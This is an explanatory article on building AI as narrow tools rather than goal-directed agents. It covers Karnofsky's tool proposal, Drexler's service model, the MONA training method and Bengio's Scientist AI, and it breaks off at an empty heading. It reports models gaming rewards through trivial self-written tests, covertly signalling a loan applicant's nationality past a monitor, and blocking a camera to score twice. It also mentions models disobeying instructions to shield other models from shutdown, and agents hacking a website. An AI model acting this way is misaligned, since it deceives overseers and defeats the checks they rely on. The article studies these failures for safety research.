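# AI systems built as narrow tools instead of goal-directed agents

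## What narrow tools are and how they differ from goal-directed agents

Tool AI is a proposal to build advanced artificial intelligence (AI) as systems that perform a limited function when a person calls on them, such as answering a question, drafting a plan or carrying out one set task, and then do nothing until the next call. The alternative is the AI agent, which receives a goal and works towards it in the world, choosing its own steps. Much recent development has moved towards agents. *Math for AI Safety* (Levine, 2026) contrasts the first chatbots, which replied to a prompt and stopped, with successors that browse the web, run code they have written and complete complex projects.

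Holden Karnofsky, co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, made the idea prominent in 2012, and contributors to the discussion forum LessWrong credit him with the term. He was criticising the Singularity Institute, a research group that worked on how to give a future artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system with mental abilities as broad as a person's, goals friendly to humanity. In a passage that a reader reposted as *Holden Karnofsky’s Singularity Institute Objection 2*, Karnofsky objected that the institute assumed, with little or no argument, that AGI would be an agent, when every application he knew of either ran as a tool or could easily do so.

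### Goals, agents and tools

A system is goal-directed when an observer can best predict its behaviour by assuming that it chooses actions for their effect on some outcome, and when it adapts to changing circumstances so that it still reaches that outcome. The assumption must predict the behaviour better than a plain description of the system's rules would, because, as Karnofsky noted, one can fit a utility function (a rule that assigns a number to every outcome) to any set of actions. Being able to describe a program as if it had a goal therefore doesn't show that it is goal-directed.

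The ability to change course also matters, as a thermostat shows. Levine treats agency as a matter of degree. A thermostat ranks low, a chess engine that plans many moves ahead ranks higher, and a human being, who picks goals and pursues them for years, ranks higher still. He then imagines the thermostat connected to an air conditioner instead of a heater. As the temperature drops, the thermostat keeps the air conditioner running, and the room gets colder. The thermostat had kept the room warm only while its wiring was unchanged. To keep succeeding after such changes, a system would need some model of what each mechanism does.

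An agent is a goal-directed system that also acts on the world, over many steps, without anyone approving each step. The goal usually comes from a person, but it doesn't have to. In July 2026, hundreds of AI agents took up the goal of hacking Hugging Face, a website where developers share AI models. According to Levine, the goal came from another AI agent rather than a human.

A tool performs a limited function when someone calls it, and leaves people to choose the goals and decide what happens next. This definition concerns the tool's role in a larger system, not how it works internally. A chess program that displays its best move and leaves the player to make it is a tool, even though it has searched extensively for a win. Karnofsky was therefore right to count the chess program Rybka among his examples of software that can run as a tool, and Levine is also right to use a chess engine to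 illustrate the pursuit of a goal.

### Karnofsky's two procedures

Karnofsky used Google Maps as his model of a tool. It scores possible routes on factors such as distance and likely traffic, then displays the best one. The user can print the route, send it to a friend, or, if they dislike it, change the settings and ask again. Karnofsky drew two general procedures from this example.

| | Tool | Agent |
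|---|---|---|
| Step 1 | Calculate which action A would maximise a quantity P, given the data D | Make the same calculation |
| Step 2 | Explain the calculation to the user: what A is, what it would probably lead to along the way, which other actions also score well | Carry out A |

In symbols, both programs find A* = argmax P(A; D), where P(A; D) is the value of P that the program predicts for action A from the data D. The tool therefore plans as well as the agent does, and they differ only in what happens to A* afterwards. The tool also takes D as fixed. If more data would improve the answer, it reports this and suggests how people might collect them. Karnofsky held that wherever programmers can separate finding A* from executing it, they can replace the instruction to execute with an instruction to communicate. Neither of the tool's steps instructs it to bring about a high value of P in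 the world, so he thought that describing it as "wanting" anything was a category error.

The year before, Karnofsky had described a simpler, two-line program to the programmer Jaan Tallinn in the emails that follow *Phone conversation, 5/10/11* (Karnofsky and Tallinn, 2011). One line feeds data and a hypothetical action to a prediction function, and the other prints the prediction. The user thinks up the action and the program only estimates what would follow from it, whereas the 2012 procedure searches through the possible actions itself. That is a considerable step, because a program that searches may return an action nobody had thought of.

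Tallinn doubted that anyone could easily define a class of systems without goals. He wrote that a system that answers questions may in effect maximise the probability that its answer is true, and that nearly every AI system contains sub-functions that explicitly maximise something. This is a fair objection to the claim that tools contain no maximising, but it leaves open whether a system maximises only within its own calculations or also by acting on the world. A route planner that minimises estimated travel time in its calculations differs from a program that clears the roads to achieve that time.

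### Three kinds of tool

Suppose a company has to move its records from an old database to a new one. The records sit in tables that depend on one another. For example, each invoice in one table points to a customer in another. The company could use AI for the move in several ways.

A question answerer, which much of the literature calls an oracle, returns an answer or a probability and does nothing else. When an engineer asks which tables depend on which, it returns a list, and the engineer decides what to do with it. Its developers optimise it for accuracy. Levine describes an imaginary tool with a very narrow function, proving mathematical inequalities. It returns either a proof that a computer can check or the word "unknown", and its developers score it on the share of test problems it proves within a fixed time and length. In one of Levine's failure cases, the tool returns a correct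 proof of a weaker statement than the mathematician intended.

A plan proposer searches for a course of action and shows it to a person instead of carrying it out. For the company, it drafts 1,000 steps, with the order in which to copy the tables, the checks to run after each one and the night to switch off the old system. The staff may follow, amend or reject the plan. Its developers optimise it for the predicted result of a plan if someone carried it out. That condition is easy to lose. *Tools versus agents* (Armstrong, 2012) examined Karnofsky's procedures, and readers who commented on the essay distinguished two things that a plan proposer might do. It might correctly report which plans would score highest if people adopted them, or it might produce whatever report would itself lead to the highest score once people had read it. A program that does the second chooses its words for their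 effect on the reader, which makes it goal-directed even though it only prints text.

A task executor carries out one specified task within fixed limits of time and resources, then stops. For example, it might be given an hour to convert a customer table, with permission to read the old table and write the new one, and then report success or failure. Its developers optimise it to complete the task within those limits. Because it acts directly, its mistakes can reach the records before anyone has seen them, but a person still chooses the task and decides what to do next.

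A goal-directed agent told to move a company onto a new system keeps working until the move is done. It works out the dependencies, makes a plan and converts the tables. If a conversion fails, it writes another script. If a password has expired, it requests a new one or finds another way in. If the accounts department keeps entering invoices in the old system, it writes to them, or perhaps turns the old system off. The agent works out these steps itself from the outcome it is pursuing and the obstacles it meets.

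| System | Output | Optimised for | Who decides | Who acts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Question answerer | An answer or a probability | Accuracy | People | People |
| Plan proposer | A course of action, with reasons | Predicted result if someone carries out the plan | People, on the basis of what the system shows them | People |
| Task executor | One finished task or a report of failure | Completing the task within its limits | People choose the task and what follows it | The system, within its limits |
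| Agent | A changed state of affairs | Reaching the outcome | People usually set the goal, and the system chooses the steps | The system, until it reaches the goal |

There is no sharp line between the task executor and the agent. Converting a badly kept table may take hundreds of small operations and many adjustments, so an executor can be somewhat goal-directed within its task. It remains a tool because the task is small, it works within limits, and it stops at the end. If the company widens the task from one table to ten and then to all of them, and relaxes the time limit at each step, it will at some point be running an agent without having decided to.

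### Oracles, genies, sovereigns and tools

In his book *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom sorted powerful AI systems into four types, which Grace (2014) summarises for a reading group in *Superintelligence 15*. An oracle only answers questions. A genie carries out a high-level command and then waits for another. A sovereign acts autonomously in the world to pursue objectives that may be long-range. A tool, in Bostrom's use of the word, is a system without goal-directed behaviour.

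The question answerer is an oracle. The plan proposer is too, if a plan counts as an answer to the question of what to do, and one of Armstrong's readers defined tool AI this way. The task executor resembles a genie, but a genie's commands can be far larger than the task executor's. A genie could be told to "get the company onto the new system", and it would be an agent while carrying out that command. Grace points out that an AI that held an office job and never took over anything would count as a sovereign, although the name suggests a ruler. Bostrom thought there was little difference between genies and sovereigns.

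Bostrom defines tools by how they work inside, but oracles, genies and sovereigns by what they may do. An oracle can therefore be a tool, or it can be a rational agent whose only permitted action is to answer. This difference mattered a great deal to Karnofsky, who was proposing a system with no motives to restrain. The oracles he had seen the Singularity Institute discuss were mostly agents in a box that had their own utility functions and that humans hoped to control by force.

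According to Bostrom, each type can more or less imitate the others, so all can ultimately achieve the same things. A genie that describes what it is about to do and waits for consent serves as an oracle. A staff that follows every line of a plan proposer's output gets the same result as an agent, only more slowly. The types differ in the kind of control they offer people, so Grace places them on two scales, goal-directedness and human oversight. She observes that either one can broadly substitute for the other, since a machine needs to direct itself less when a person directs it more. She allows exceptions, such as a program that reads scientific papers all day and writes readable books about them without supervision and without aiming at any outcome, but she thinks such "autonomous tools" are plausible only for a limited range of tasks.

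### Knowledge, freedom to act and the pursuit of goals

Arguments about tools often conflate how much a system knows, how freely it can act and whether it pursues goals. *The Scientist AI* (Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) separates these by dividing agency into intelligence, affordances and goal-directedness, each a matter of degree. Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues work at LawZero, an organisation trying to build a highly intelligent AI without goals of its own.

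Fornasiere and colleagues call a system agentic to the extent that it scores high on affordances, goal-directedness and intelligence. Affordances are the actions open to a system. A weighing scale can only display a weight, while a language model with internet access can send emails, query databases and run code. Goal-directedness is the capacity to prefer one outcome to another, all else being equal, and to favour behaviour that leads to the preferred one. A chess engine is goal-directed because it prefers winning to losing. Intelligence covers learning, memory and reasoning, and how efficiently a system acquires and uses them. Their starting idea is that removing any one of the three substantially reduces the risk. However intelligent a system is, it cannot affect the world without affordances, and it has no reason to use them in any particular direction without goals.

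The word "substantially" matters because even the weighing scale has an affordance, since people read the display and act on it. A plan proposer whose readers follow its advice can affect a great deal. A system without goals can also do harm, as when a faulty script with permission to delete records deletes them. LawZero's threshold for a preference is also low. A classifier whose designers give one class double weight has a preference by this standard, though like the thermostat it would do nothing to protect its favoured outcome if someone changed its surroundings.

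The phrase "narrow tool" obscures breadth of knowledge more easily than the other two properties. "Narrow AI" commonly means a program that is competent in a single field, but a narrow tool is narrow in function and can have knowledge of any breadth. Karnofsky, for example, proposed an AGI that runs in tool mode. The company's question answerer may have learned every programming language, the tax code and the history of accounting, and it still returns only a list of tables. The opposite combination is common too. An automated trading program has little information about anything except markets, yet it buys and sells all day to make a profit.

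A system can also become goal-directed late in its construction. According to Fornasiere and colleagues, a language model that only estimates how human text continues is not goal-directed as a predictor, but developers can easily make it so. They can train it further to follow instructions or earn rewards, or they can build a scaffold around it, which is ordinary program code that calls the model repeatedly, passes it information and acts on its outputs. Sampling text is sometimes enough when the context sets up a goal, because the model imitates human writers, who are agents. The same model can therefore be part of a tool in one product and an agent in another, and examining the model alone would not reveal which.

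### The claim in dispute

Defenders of tools claim that they would be nearly as useful as agents and easier to build safely. Karnofsky expected an AGI in tool mode to be extraordinarily useful and far safer than the same AGI in agent mode. He meant safety from the system's own pursuit of goals, not from its owners. In 2011 he had told Tallinn that a strong general predictor would be enormously dangerous because it would help its user get whatever the user wanted. It is less clear that tools are easier to build. One reader took Karnofsky's critique to argue mainly that tools are safer, and other writers deny that developers can choose between tools and agents. *Aren't AIs just tools?*, from If Anyone Builds It, argues that engineers cannot make AIs docile tools merely by wishing it, since AIs tend to behave more like agents as training makes them more effective.

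People disagree on three questions, one of which is whether a system can solve hard problems without pursuing goals. Karnofsky thought, though not with high confidence, that intelligence involves considering possible actions and scoring them before any action is taken. Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Singularity Institute had already argued that an AI needs goals even to decide how to think, for instance to plan what knowledge to acquire. If Yudkowsky is right, a question-answering system that can untangle a really difficult database has internal goals, even if its output looks modest.

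It is also unclear whether people can rely on outputs that they cannot fully check. An engineer can test a list of dependencies in an afternoon, but a plan of 1,000 steps is much harder to check. Armstrong points out that people who judge such plans depend on the tool's own summary of them.

Narrow tools need human work because someone has to give the instructions and consent they wait for. For a company, this could mean making a thousand separate decisions. Grace suggests that this extra work may be small compared with the value of avoiding a catastrophe, but still too much for closely supervised AIs to compete with more autonomous ones.

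## The case for building AI as many bounded services

The Singularity Institute hoped to make a powerful agent safe by giving it the right utility function before switching it on. In *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)* (2012), Karnofsky imagined that the institute had done this as well as anyone could, with a formal argument that the function was friendly, checked by 100 of the world's most intelligent and relevantly experienced people. He still put the probability of a disastrous outcome above 90 per cent. He admitted that he had no tight argument for this figure, but he quoted Wei Dai, a LessWrong contributor, on cryptography, where researchers prove a scheme secure and later find that the proof was wrong or that they had defined "secure" wrongly. Underlying Karnofsky's view was a belief that complex plans usually fail when people get no feedback along the way.

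A tool shows people what it proposes before anything happens. Google Maps shows the whole route, so a driver who sees that it crosses a flooded road can ask for another. Karnofsky wanted an AGI to work in the same way. Suppose a company moving its database receives a plan that switches off the old system before copying the invoices. The staff can see the error and remove the step, whether the system misunderstood the request, lacked some data or reasoned badly. Karnofsky expected tools to make such mistakes and sometimes to rank the wrong option first, but he saw no reason for a tool to hide them, because it isn't instructed to get its plans accepted. This protection is limited by how well people can understand what the tool shows them, and Yudkowsky replied that Google Maps is far too simple to represent anything as complex as a human brain.

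Karnofsky also thought that people should picture AGI as a tool by default. In his view, existing software already worked that way and kept overtaking people at new tasks. Even Watson, which competed on the quiz show *Jeopardy!*, could list its top answers with a score for each. Some people told him that AGI would come from a program rewriting its own code, and that such a program would have to be an agent. He answered that developers could put a tool through a set number of rounds of improvement and get a better tool at the end. If a tool needed more data, people could review each of its proposals for collecting it, then stop reviewing the steps that had proved reliable.

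The case for bounded services has proved weak as a forecast of what developers would choose to build, since many now build agents on purpose. It is stronger as a claim about what they could build, because the models inside those agents can also run as tools.

### Drexler's account of how AI develops

*Reframing Superintelligence* (Drexler, 2019) describes a world full of AI programs, rather than the single program Karnofsky had described. K. Eric Drexler, who came to the subject from nanotechnology, wrote the report at the University of Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute and called his model Comprehensive AI Services, or CAIS. He starts from how people actually produce AI, through research and development.

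AI research and development consists of many loosely connected jobs. Researchers invent training algorithms, write benchmarks, search for better network designs and develop chips. Application developers consult customers, build prototypes, test them and deal with complaints. None of these jobs requires someone who can do everything, so developers can automate them one at a time. Some of this automation had begun by 2019, when Drexler pointed to programs that discovered better neural-network designs and training algorithms. People still had to define the range of options the programs searched.

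This process produces a service. Shah (2019), in a summary also titled *Reframing Superintelligence*, defines a service as an AI system that produces bounded results for a task, using bounded resources in bounded time. Drexler's favourite example is translation. A superb translator might need deep knowledge of history, chemistry and engineering, but its job is to turn one text into another and then stop.

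The limits matter because an agent that pursues an outcome indefinitely has a reason to keep itself running and acquire resources, which help with almost any goal. Bostrom called such aims convergent instrumental goals. They are no use to a system whose job ends when it finishes translating a page. Bostrom had also argued that almost any level of intelligence can be combined with almost any goal. People usually take this as a warning that a highly intelligent machine might have a terrible goal, but Drexler drew the more hopeful conclusion that such a machine might have a small goal with a deadline.

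"Comprehensive" in CAIS means what "general" means in AGI, which is that the system can cover any task people bring to it. Drexler argues that a collection of narrow services could do this because making a new service is also a task. Suppose a company wants a system that reads handwritten delivery notes, and no existing service does that. One service could discuss the request with the staff, another could propose designs, and others could train the model, attack it to find its weaknesses and monitor it after release. If the services that make services become good enough, the collection can cover any task, even though no single service can.

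The same reasoning explains how AI progress could accelerate without a machine that improves itself. In the 1960s I. J. Good suggested that machines able to design better machines would set off an "intelligence explosion", and later writers mostly pictured a single agent rewriting its own code. Drexler argues that if advances in AI gradually automate all human tasks, they will gradually automate AI research too, because it consists of human tasks. Better tools help make better tools, and the improvement happens across the whole research process.

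Drexler thinks people find this hard to picture because humans learn and act with the same brain. Software developers can separate the two. A released system can be a fixed program that learns nothing while it works, while a central team gathers data from every copy, trains a successor and tests it before release. A team working on self-driving cars could learn from millions of miles of driving a day. Drexler also argues that people can supervise the process without slowing it much. Basic research needs little supervision, because a better training algorithm has no effect on the world until someone applies it. Applications need a lot, but some of that work, such as finding out what customers want, is already part of making a product.

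### Agents as an optional product

On this account, the research process can make agents but doesn't need them to run. Drexler considered two reasons why AGI agents might still be unavoidable: self-improving AI will turn into an agent, and agents would be too valuable not to build. He thought his account of automated research already answered the first. He answered the second by saying that people value AI for what it does, such as driving a car, designing a spacecraft or proving a theorem, and that services could do all of it. He wrote that anyone who says an agent could offer more has either misunderstood the model or doubts that it is feasible. This comes close to making it true by definition that services can do everything an agent could, and the main dispute left is whether the model is feasible.

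Drexler still expected people to build agents, because they would want systems that plan and act. He counted stable agents with set tasks among the services. He thought someone would probably build an AGI agent unless others actively prevented it, since so many people want to and good services would make it easier. He hoped services would come first and help people guard against such an agent.

Even a large collection of services need not behave as a single agent. A theorem by John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern shows that anyone whose choices are consistent in certain ways acts as if to maximise the expected value of some utility function. Drexler points out that a program can meet these conditions trivially. If it acts only once, for example, its choices can't be inconsistent. The theorem also doesn't carry over from individuals to groups. One service can propose a plan while another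 looks for faults in it, and a client can consult either without the other. If both are fixed programs, they can't negotiate a common aim. Drexler accepts that some combinations might develop agent-like behaviour that nobody intended, and he wants safety researchers to find out which.

### What is supposed to be easier

The biggest simplification is that designers of services don't have to specify most human values. A utility function that guides everything a powerful agent does must motivate every useful action and no harmful one, so its designers must get all of human welfare right at once. In Drexler's example of medical research, different systems take on different research tasks under human oversight, and nobody has to define human welfare first. For common sense, he proposed that services could consult models trained on news, fiction, law and advice columns to predict what people would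 approve of before acting. Developers must still describe each task well enough, which can be hard, but a poor description of one task does less damage than a poor description of everything people care about.

Short tasks give developers the feedback that Karnofsky wanted. A translation takes seconds, and a bilingual reader can say what is wrong with it. Developers can use thousands of such reports to release a better version. Drexler expected small failures to come before large ones, giving researchers long experience of odd behaviour by the time the systems became very powerful. Feedback works best when mistakes show quickly, but if a conversion script rounds every invoice down by a penny, the company may not find out until the annual audit.

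Developers can also test one component at a time. Test results for a model that predicts human preferences, for example, are fairly easy to interpret when the model stands alone, but ambiguous when it is part of an agent with goals, because the agent might gain something by deceiving its testers. Keeping components separate also lets developers have rival systems check each other's proposals. But the whole system can be unsafe even if every part tests well, and Drexler expected harmful interactions between services to be a routine problem.

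Limits on a system's time and resources reduce the need for people to understand its internal workings. Drexler gives the example of a race car, which can't carry a busload of passengers because engineers have optimised it for speed. Likewise, if developers penalise a service for the computing it uses, optimisation removes abilities it doesn't need. Drexler writes that such components will have "no spare time to daydream about world domination". Developers can also withhold information, since even a very intelligent system couldn't reconstruct a Wikipedia article from physics alone. These safeguards depend on the objective being bounded and on developers penalising side effects. If a system were told to make as much money as possible on the internet, stronger optimisation would only make it more dangerous.

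### Training a system one step at a time

A system with a deadline can still cheat before it. Suppose the company trains a task executor to write checks for a table and then convert the table, and rewards it whenever the converted table passes. The executor may learn to write checks that anything would pass. In *MONA*, Farquhar, Varma and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2025) call this multi-step reward hacking, in which a system earns a high reward through an unwanted strategy that requires at least two steps. MONA is their training method, and the name stands for myopic optimisation with non-myopic approval.

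The method changes one part of reinforcement learning, in which a system tries actions, receives numerical rewards and becomes more likely to repeat whatever earned them. Ordinary reinforcement learning adjusts the action at step i to maximise the expected value of

rᵢ + γrᵢ₊₁ + γ²rᵢ₊₂ + … up to the end of the task,

where r is the reward at each step and γ, a number between 0 and 1, sets how much later rewards count. MONA adjusts the action to maximise only

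rᵢ + approvalᵢ,

where the second term is an overseer's estimate of how useful the action will be for the rest of the task. The overseer makes this estimate without seeing what the action leads to. The system can therefore still learn to prepare for later steps, but only in ways that the overseer recognises as useful. In the database example, the executor earns approval for thorough checks as soon as it writes them. Easy checks bring it nothing, because the reward for passing them comes later and no longer counts towards that step.

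Farquhar and colleagues prove a small theorem showing that a system trained in the ordinary way has an incentive, when it chooses an action, to control every later state and reward. Under MONA the incentive covers only the current state, the current reward and the overseer's approval, so the system could still gain by misleading the overseer about the present step. The theorem concerns only the incentives that this training creates, and a model might have picked up longer-term aims elsewhere.

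The experiments compared MONA with ordinary reinforcement learning in three settings, using the same rewards for both. In the first, a Google language model, Gemini 1.5 Flash, read a programming problem, wrote ten tests for it and then wrote a program, which the researchers scored on the model's own tests. Another language model graded the tests only for correctness, not for how much of the problem they covered. Under ordinary training, the model learned to write correct but trivial tests, such as tests that all had the same answer, and then code that passed them and did little else. Its measured reward was high, but it did badly on better tests that the researchers had held back. The model trained with MONA had a lower measured reward but did better on the held-back tests. Because Gemini was already good at such problems, the researchers had first told it to act as a bad programmer, which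 they believe affected the training in subtle ways.

In the second setting, the model rewrote a loan application to leave out the applicant's nationality, then accepted or rejected it from the rewritten text alone. A monitor penalised any mention of nationality. The researchers built the data so that nationality predicted the right decision every time, while whether the applicant's cash flow was positive or negative matched it only 70 per cent of the time. Under ordinary training, the model learned to convey nationality through tone. One application came from a Welsh teacher who earned $61,468 a year and spent $61,113. The model's rewrite was favourable. When the researchers changed "Welsh" to "English", the model instead emphasised how little money the teacher had left over. Across the data, changing nationalities sharply reduced the ordinarily trained model's score but did not affect the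 score of the model trained with MONA.

The monitor mattered less than the experiment's design suggests. In one run, the researchers accidentally reversed the monitor's sign, which rewarded the model for mentioning nationality, but the model still hid it. They think Gemini was already reluctant to mention nationality before the training. The experiment is therefore better evidence that a model can learn to hide information than that monitoring causes it to do so.

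The third setting was a simple grid in which a program had to push one block into a hole. A camera ended the task when it saw the block go in. A program trained to look many steps ahead learned to obstruct the camera with one block and then push both into the hole, scoring twice. With MONA, it pushed in one block, as intended. When the researchers added random errors to the approval scores, the program became less reliable, but they could still find a planning horizon, usually longer than one step, at which it did the job without cheating.

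The overseer has to judge actions by their expected usefulness, not by their results. Farquhar and colleagues showed this by replacing the overseer in the loan task with a frozen copy of a decision-making model and scoring each summary by the decision that followed from it. The summary-writing model soon learned to covertly include nationality in its summaries again.

### What the method costs

MONA almost by definition gets less measured reward than ordinary training, but in two of these experiments the lower reward did not reflect worse performance on the intended task. The coding model trained with MONA scored lower because it did not make its own tests easy to pass, and its programs did better on the held-out tests. The loan model scored roughly as high as possible without breaking the rule against using nationality.

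A more serious drawback is that the overseer may fail to recognise a good idea. In 2016 the Go program AlphaGo played a move against the champion Lee Sedol that experts first took for a blunder and later called brilliant. Farquhar and colleagues say that such a move would be hard, perhaps impossible, to learn with MONA, because no overseer would have approved it. Their language-model tasks had only two steps and their third setting was a toy, so the experiments can't show how large this loss would be in months of engineering or research. They don't recommend MONA for present systems, where people can still detect and correct most cheating.

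MONA also does not prevent cheating within a single step. In the coding task, for example, the model could have written a program that recognised each test and printed the expected answer. Developers therefore need to make the steps small enough to judge, but smaller steps require more judgements.

### Whether integrated systems would do better

A system that learns only what its overseers understand may be less competitive than one without that restriction. Richard Ngo had made a similar argument against Drexler's AI services in *Comments on Comprehensive AI Services* (2019), written after several conversations with Drexler. Ngo agreed that services might replace people in most intellectually demanding jobs well before anyone built a single superhuman AGI, but he doubted that they would remain competitive after that. He argued that it is hard to make powerful services safe individually,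 and hard to combine weak ones into anything that can match a unified agent.

Ngo gave the essay he was writing as an example of a task that is hard to divide. As he wrote, he relied on an overall impression of Drexler's ideas, which drew on conversations, reading and wide background knowledge, and which kept changing. He couldn't see how one service could hold that understanding while another did the writing. He objected to building systems from parts that people have to specify or understand, though not to systems made of parts in general, because machine-learning researchers kept getting better results from end-to-end training, in which a single network learns the whole task and develops its own internal structure. He remarked that one could call each lobe of the human brain a service, and the combination would still be unsafe in all the usual ways.

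Ngo added that people use much the same mental abilities for most of what they do. If many services need the same abilities, it would be more efficient to build those abilities once, in a system that picks up new tasks as quickly as a person does. Even a real collection of services would need a coordinator with broad knowledge of the world and the ability to follow complicated plans over long periods, which would make it look a good deal like an agent. Ngo guessed that Drexler would build the coordinator from bounded services too, in which case they disagreed about how well such a coordinator would compete. Both, however, saw a danger that companies would remove slow human managers and give the combined system an open-ended goal such as maximising shareholder value.

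Shah shared the doubt about performance. He expected services to arrive first, because structured approaches need less computing power. But he also expected a single agent to outperform them at most tasks once someone could build one. Drexler anticipated some of this in his report. He accepted end-to-end training for individual services, but maintained that broad abilities are best built by combining focused ones, as human organisations do. He also observed that networks trained on seemingly indivisible tasks learn to divide the labour internally. This is a fair reply to the view that intelligence has no parts, but it helps less with safety, because developers can't easily test or limit internal parts they didn't design.

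In the discussion below Shah's summary, Wei Dai asked why someone wouldn't assemble an agent from services as soon as the services existed. Shah replied that existing methods trained systems to plan only over limited periods, and that very long-range planning might need a separate breakthrough. Dai then asked why that breakthrough should come later than all the others Drexler's services would need. Shah said he shared Drexler's intuition but didn't really know why he had it.

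### What language models changed

Drexler had imagined specialised systems for specialised services, but a single language model can translate, summarise, write code and answer medical questions. By 2023 he accepted that this had significantly, though not decisively, weakened his argument that a general agent would be more complicated to build than a set of services. General agents now seemed easier to reach than he had thought, and he thought people would probably develop them. He was also worried that a model able to imitate all sorts of people could imitate a dangerous one.

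He thought the new models supported his case in other respects. They had acquired wide knowledge from text without pursuing goals in the world, and developers could adapt them to a narrow task with further training or a suitable prompt. As he had hoped, they could also predict human approval well enough to warn another system that a plan was unacceptable.

The comparison with the race car and the bus has held up worst. Drexler wrote that an efficient translation system would never plan a vehicle's path, but a general language model can attempt both. Developers who want a bounded service can therefore no longer rely on the system lacking other abilities, and have to limit it from outside. The model that converts the company's customer table may be able to plan the entire move, and only the limits on its access and time keep it to one small job.

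## The case for a predictor trained without a stake in outcomes

Limits on access and time restrict what a model can do, but they don't remove any goals it acquired in training. Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist who won the Turing Award in 2018, wants to change the training instead. His design, Scientist AI, takes a statement in ordinary language and returns the probability that it is true.

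Bengio and twelve co-authors proposed the design in 2025, in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*. In the abstract on LawZero's *Research* page, they warn that AI companies were concentrating on agents able to do almost any human task, which could serve malicious users or permanently escape human control. In July 2026, Bengio, Richardson and colleagues followed with a formal safety argument, *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, which sets out conditions under which training would be very unlikely to produce a dangerous predictor. Their design is the most developed current one for a question answerer without goals, but the case for it is theoretical and they report no experiments.

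### Goals that nobody specified

Developers usually train a language model first to predict human text and then to give answers that people approve of. Bengio and colleagues think both stages can produce "implicit agency", meaning goal-directed behaviour that no designer specified and that may not show in the system's answers. People write to pursue their own aims, and they want to stay alive, so a model that closely imitates their writing may pick up the same drives. The second stage rewards answers for their effect on the person rating them, and both accuracy and flattery can win that person's approval. LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) places flattery at the mild end of a range that extends to deception and resistance to shutdown.

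Rob Wiblin interviewed Bengio in April 2026 for 80,000 Hours, a careers non-profit, and was surprised that Bengio gave so much weight to the first stage even though companies were openly training agents to pursue goals. Bengio cited experiments in which models disobeyed instructions in order to protect other models from shutdown. He couldn't see how this would help a model reach its own goals, whereas people often protect others like themselves. This is some evidence that the models were imitating people, but it doesn't show whether they had a lasting goal or were playing a part the situation suggested. Wiblin noted that a model playing a part could still do harm.

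The design relies on the difference between predicting an agent and being one. A predictor can estimate that a fraudster will lie to a bank without itself lying. Bengio said that earlier writers had assumed developers would reward oracles for the accuracy of their future predictions. Such an oracle could gain by lying now to get more computing power later, or by making the world easier to predict, for instance by getting rid of people. LawZero would instead train its predictor to explain a fixed record of the past.

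### Recording who said what

The first stage of the Scientist AI pipeline, contextualisation, would turn most training text into records that somebody said something, which Bengio and colleagues call communication acts. If the accounts department of the company moving its database emails that the new invoice table is complete, the email would become a record that the department said so on a certain date. That record is true even if half the invoices are missing. Even "Hello!", which can't be true or false, would become a true record that somebody said it.

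In the data, they use a second form, factual syntax, only for direct measurements, proved theorems and program outputs. For example, they would record a program's count of the rows in the invoice table as a fact. They also use this form to express hypotheses whose truth the data don't record, such as "the invoice table is complete". The predictor has to estimate the probability of these hypotheses.

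Bengio told 80,000 Hours that engineers could label whole databases as either verified facts or people's assertions, without judging each statement, and that a small share of errors would do little damage. The verified facts mainly teach the predictor what statements about reality look like. A predictor that has learned the factual form from theorems and programs should also be able to answer questions in that form about people and politics. To help with this, training always includes "X is true" among the possible explanations for why someone asserted X. For example, to explain an email saying that a table is complete, the predictor must estimate the probability that the table is complete, and it may also consider that the department wants the project finished.

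Bengio and colleagues expect training to favour factual explanations because one fact can account for many records. The Earth being round, for example, explains measurements, travellers' reports and textbooks in every language. Wiblin objected that current models already answer correctly that the Earth is round, however many people claim it is flat. Bengio agreed, but said that they reproduce biases that most of the population shares. Shared errors are also harder for Scientist AI, since it can separate the truth from what nearly everyone says only if its data contain some independent evidence.

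### Estimating the posterior

The predictor's target is the Bayesian posterior, which is the set of probabilities that results from taking some starting probabilities, called the prior, and updating them on the evidence. In symbols,

Pₙ(y | x) = P₀(y | x, Dₙ),

where P₀ is the prior, Dₙ is the set of n training records, y is the statement in question and x is its context.

Some invented numbers show how the updating works. Suppose the invoice table has a 50 per cent prior probability of being complete. The accounts department would call it complete 95 per cent of the time if it were, and 60 per cent of the time if it weren't. After the department's email calling it complete, the probability is 0.95 × 0.5 / (0.95 × 0.5 + 0.6 × 0.5), or about 61 per cent. The email raises the probability only slightly because the department would quite likely have sent it even if the table were incomplete.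 Suppose a program then finds the same number of rows in the old and new tables, which happens 99 per cent of the time with a complete table and 5 per cent of the time with an incomplete one, whatever the department says. This raises the probability from 61 to about 97 per cent.

The prior in Scientist AI covers causal models, which are accounts of what causes what, and favours those with shorter descriptions. Nobody can compute the exact posterior for every statement in a language, so a neural network, Q, approximates it. Its training objective, J, equals zero only when all of Q's answers match the posterior. Bengio and colleagues call such a predictor honest in the narrow sense that its answers, which can still be wrong, depend on the prior, the data and the range of models considered, and never on their effects.

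Q can answer directly or with the help of an explainer, a second model that proposes intermediate statements. For the invoice table, it might propose "the script skipped invoices without a customer number" and "200 old invoices have no customer number". Q estimates the probability of each statement and then, in light of them, the probability that the table is complete. The system does this with several sets of statements and averages the results. The explainer doesn't need to be neutral, because Q evaluates whatever it proposes. Fornasiere and colleagues compare the arrangement to mathematical proof systems in which a limited but trustworthy verifier checks the work of a powerful but untrusted prover.

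### Releasing or withholding the answer

A scaffold passes the user's question to the predictor and decides what to do with the result. Before releasing an answer it puts a second question to the same network, about the probability of some specified harm, H, if the answer goes out and if it doesn't. The guardrail compares the two probabilities as log-odds, where logit p = ln(p / (1 − p)), and withholds the answer if

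logit Q(H | release) − logit Q(H | withhold) ≥ α.

On this scale, doubling a risk adds about 0.69, whether it rises from one in 1,000 to two in 1,000 or from one in a million to two in a million. People choose the threshold α according to how much risk they will accept. They also describe H in ordinary language, so they don't need to write a formula for harm. If the description is ambiguous, an honest predictor gives some weight to each reading, which makes a dangerous answer less likely to be judged harmless.

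The rule is suitable only where not answering is the safe choice. That holds for a request for bomb-making instructions, but not for a hospital that depends on the system in an emergency, and Bengio and colleagues say such settings need a separate analysis. The scaffold also handles self-fulfilling predictions by checking what would follow if it released a particular answer. Fornasiere and colleagues would also bar public users from asking how agents would behave, since an accurate prediction of how an expert chemist would make a drug would also tell the user how to make it.

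### Training that ignores consequences

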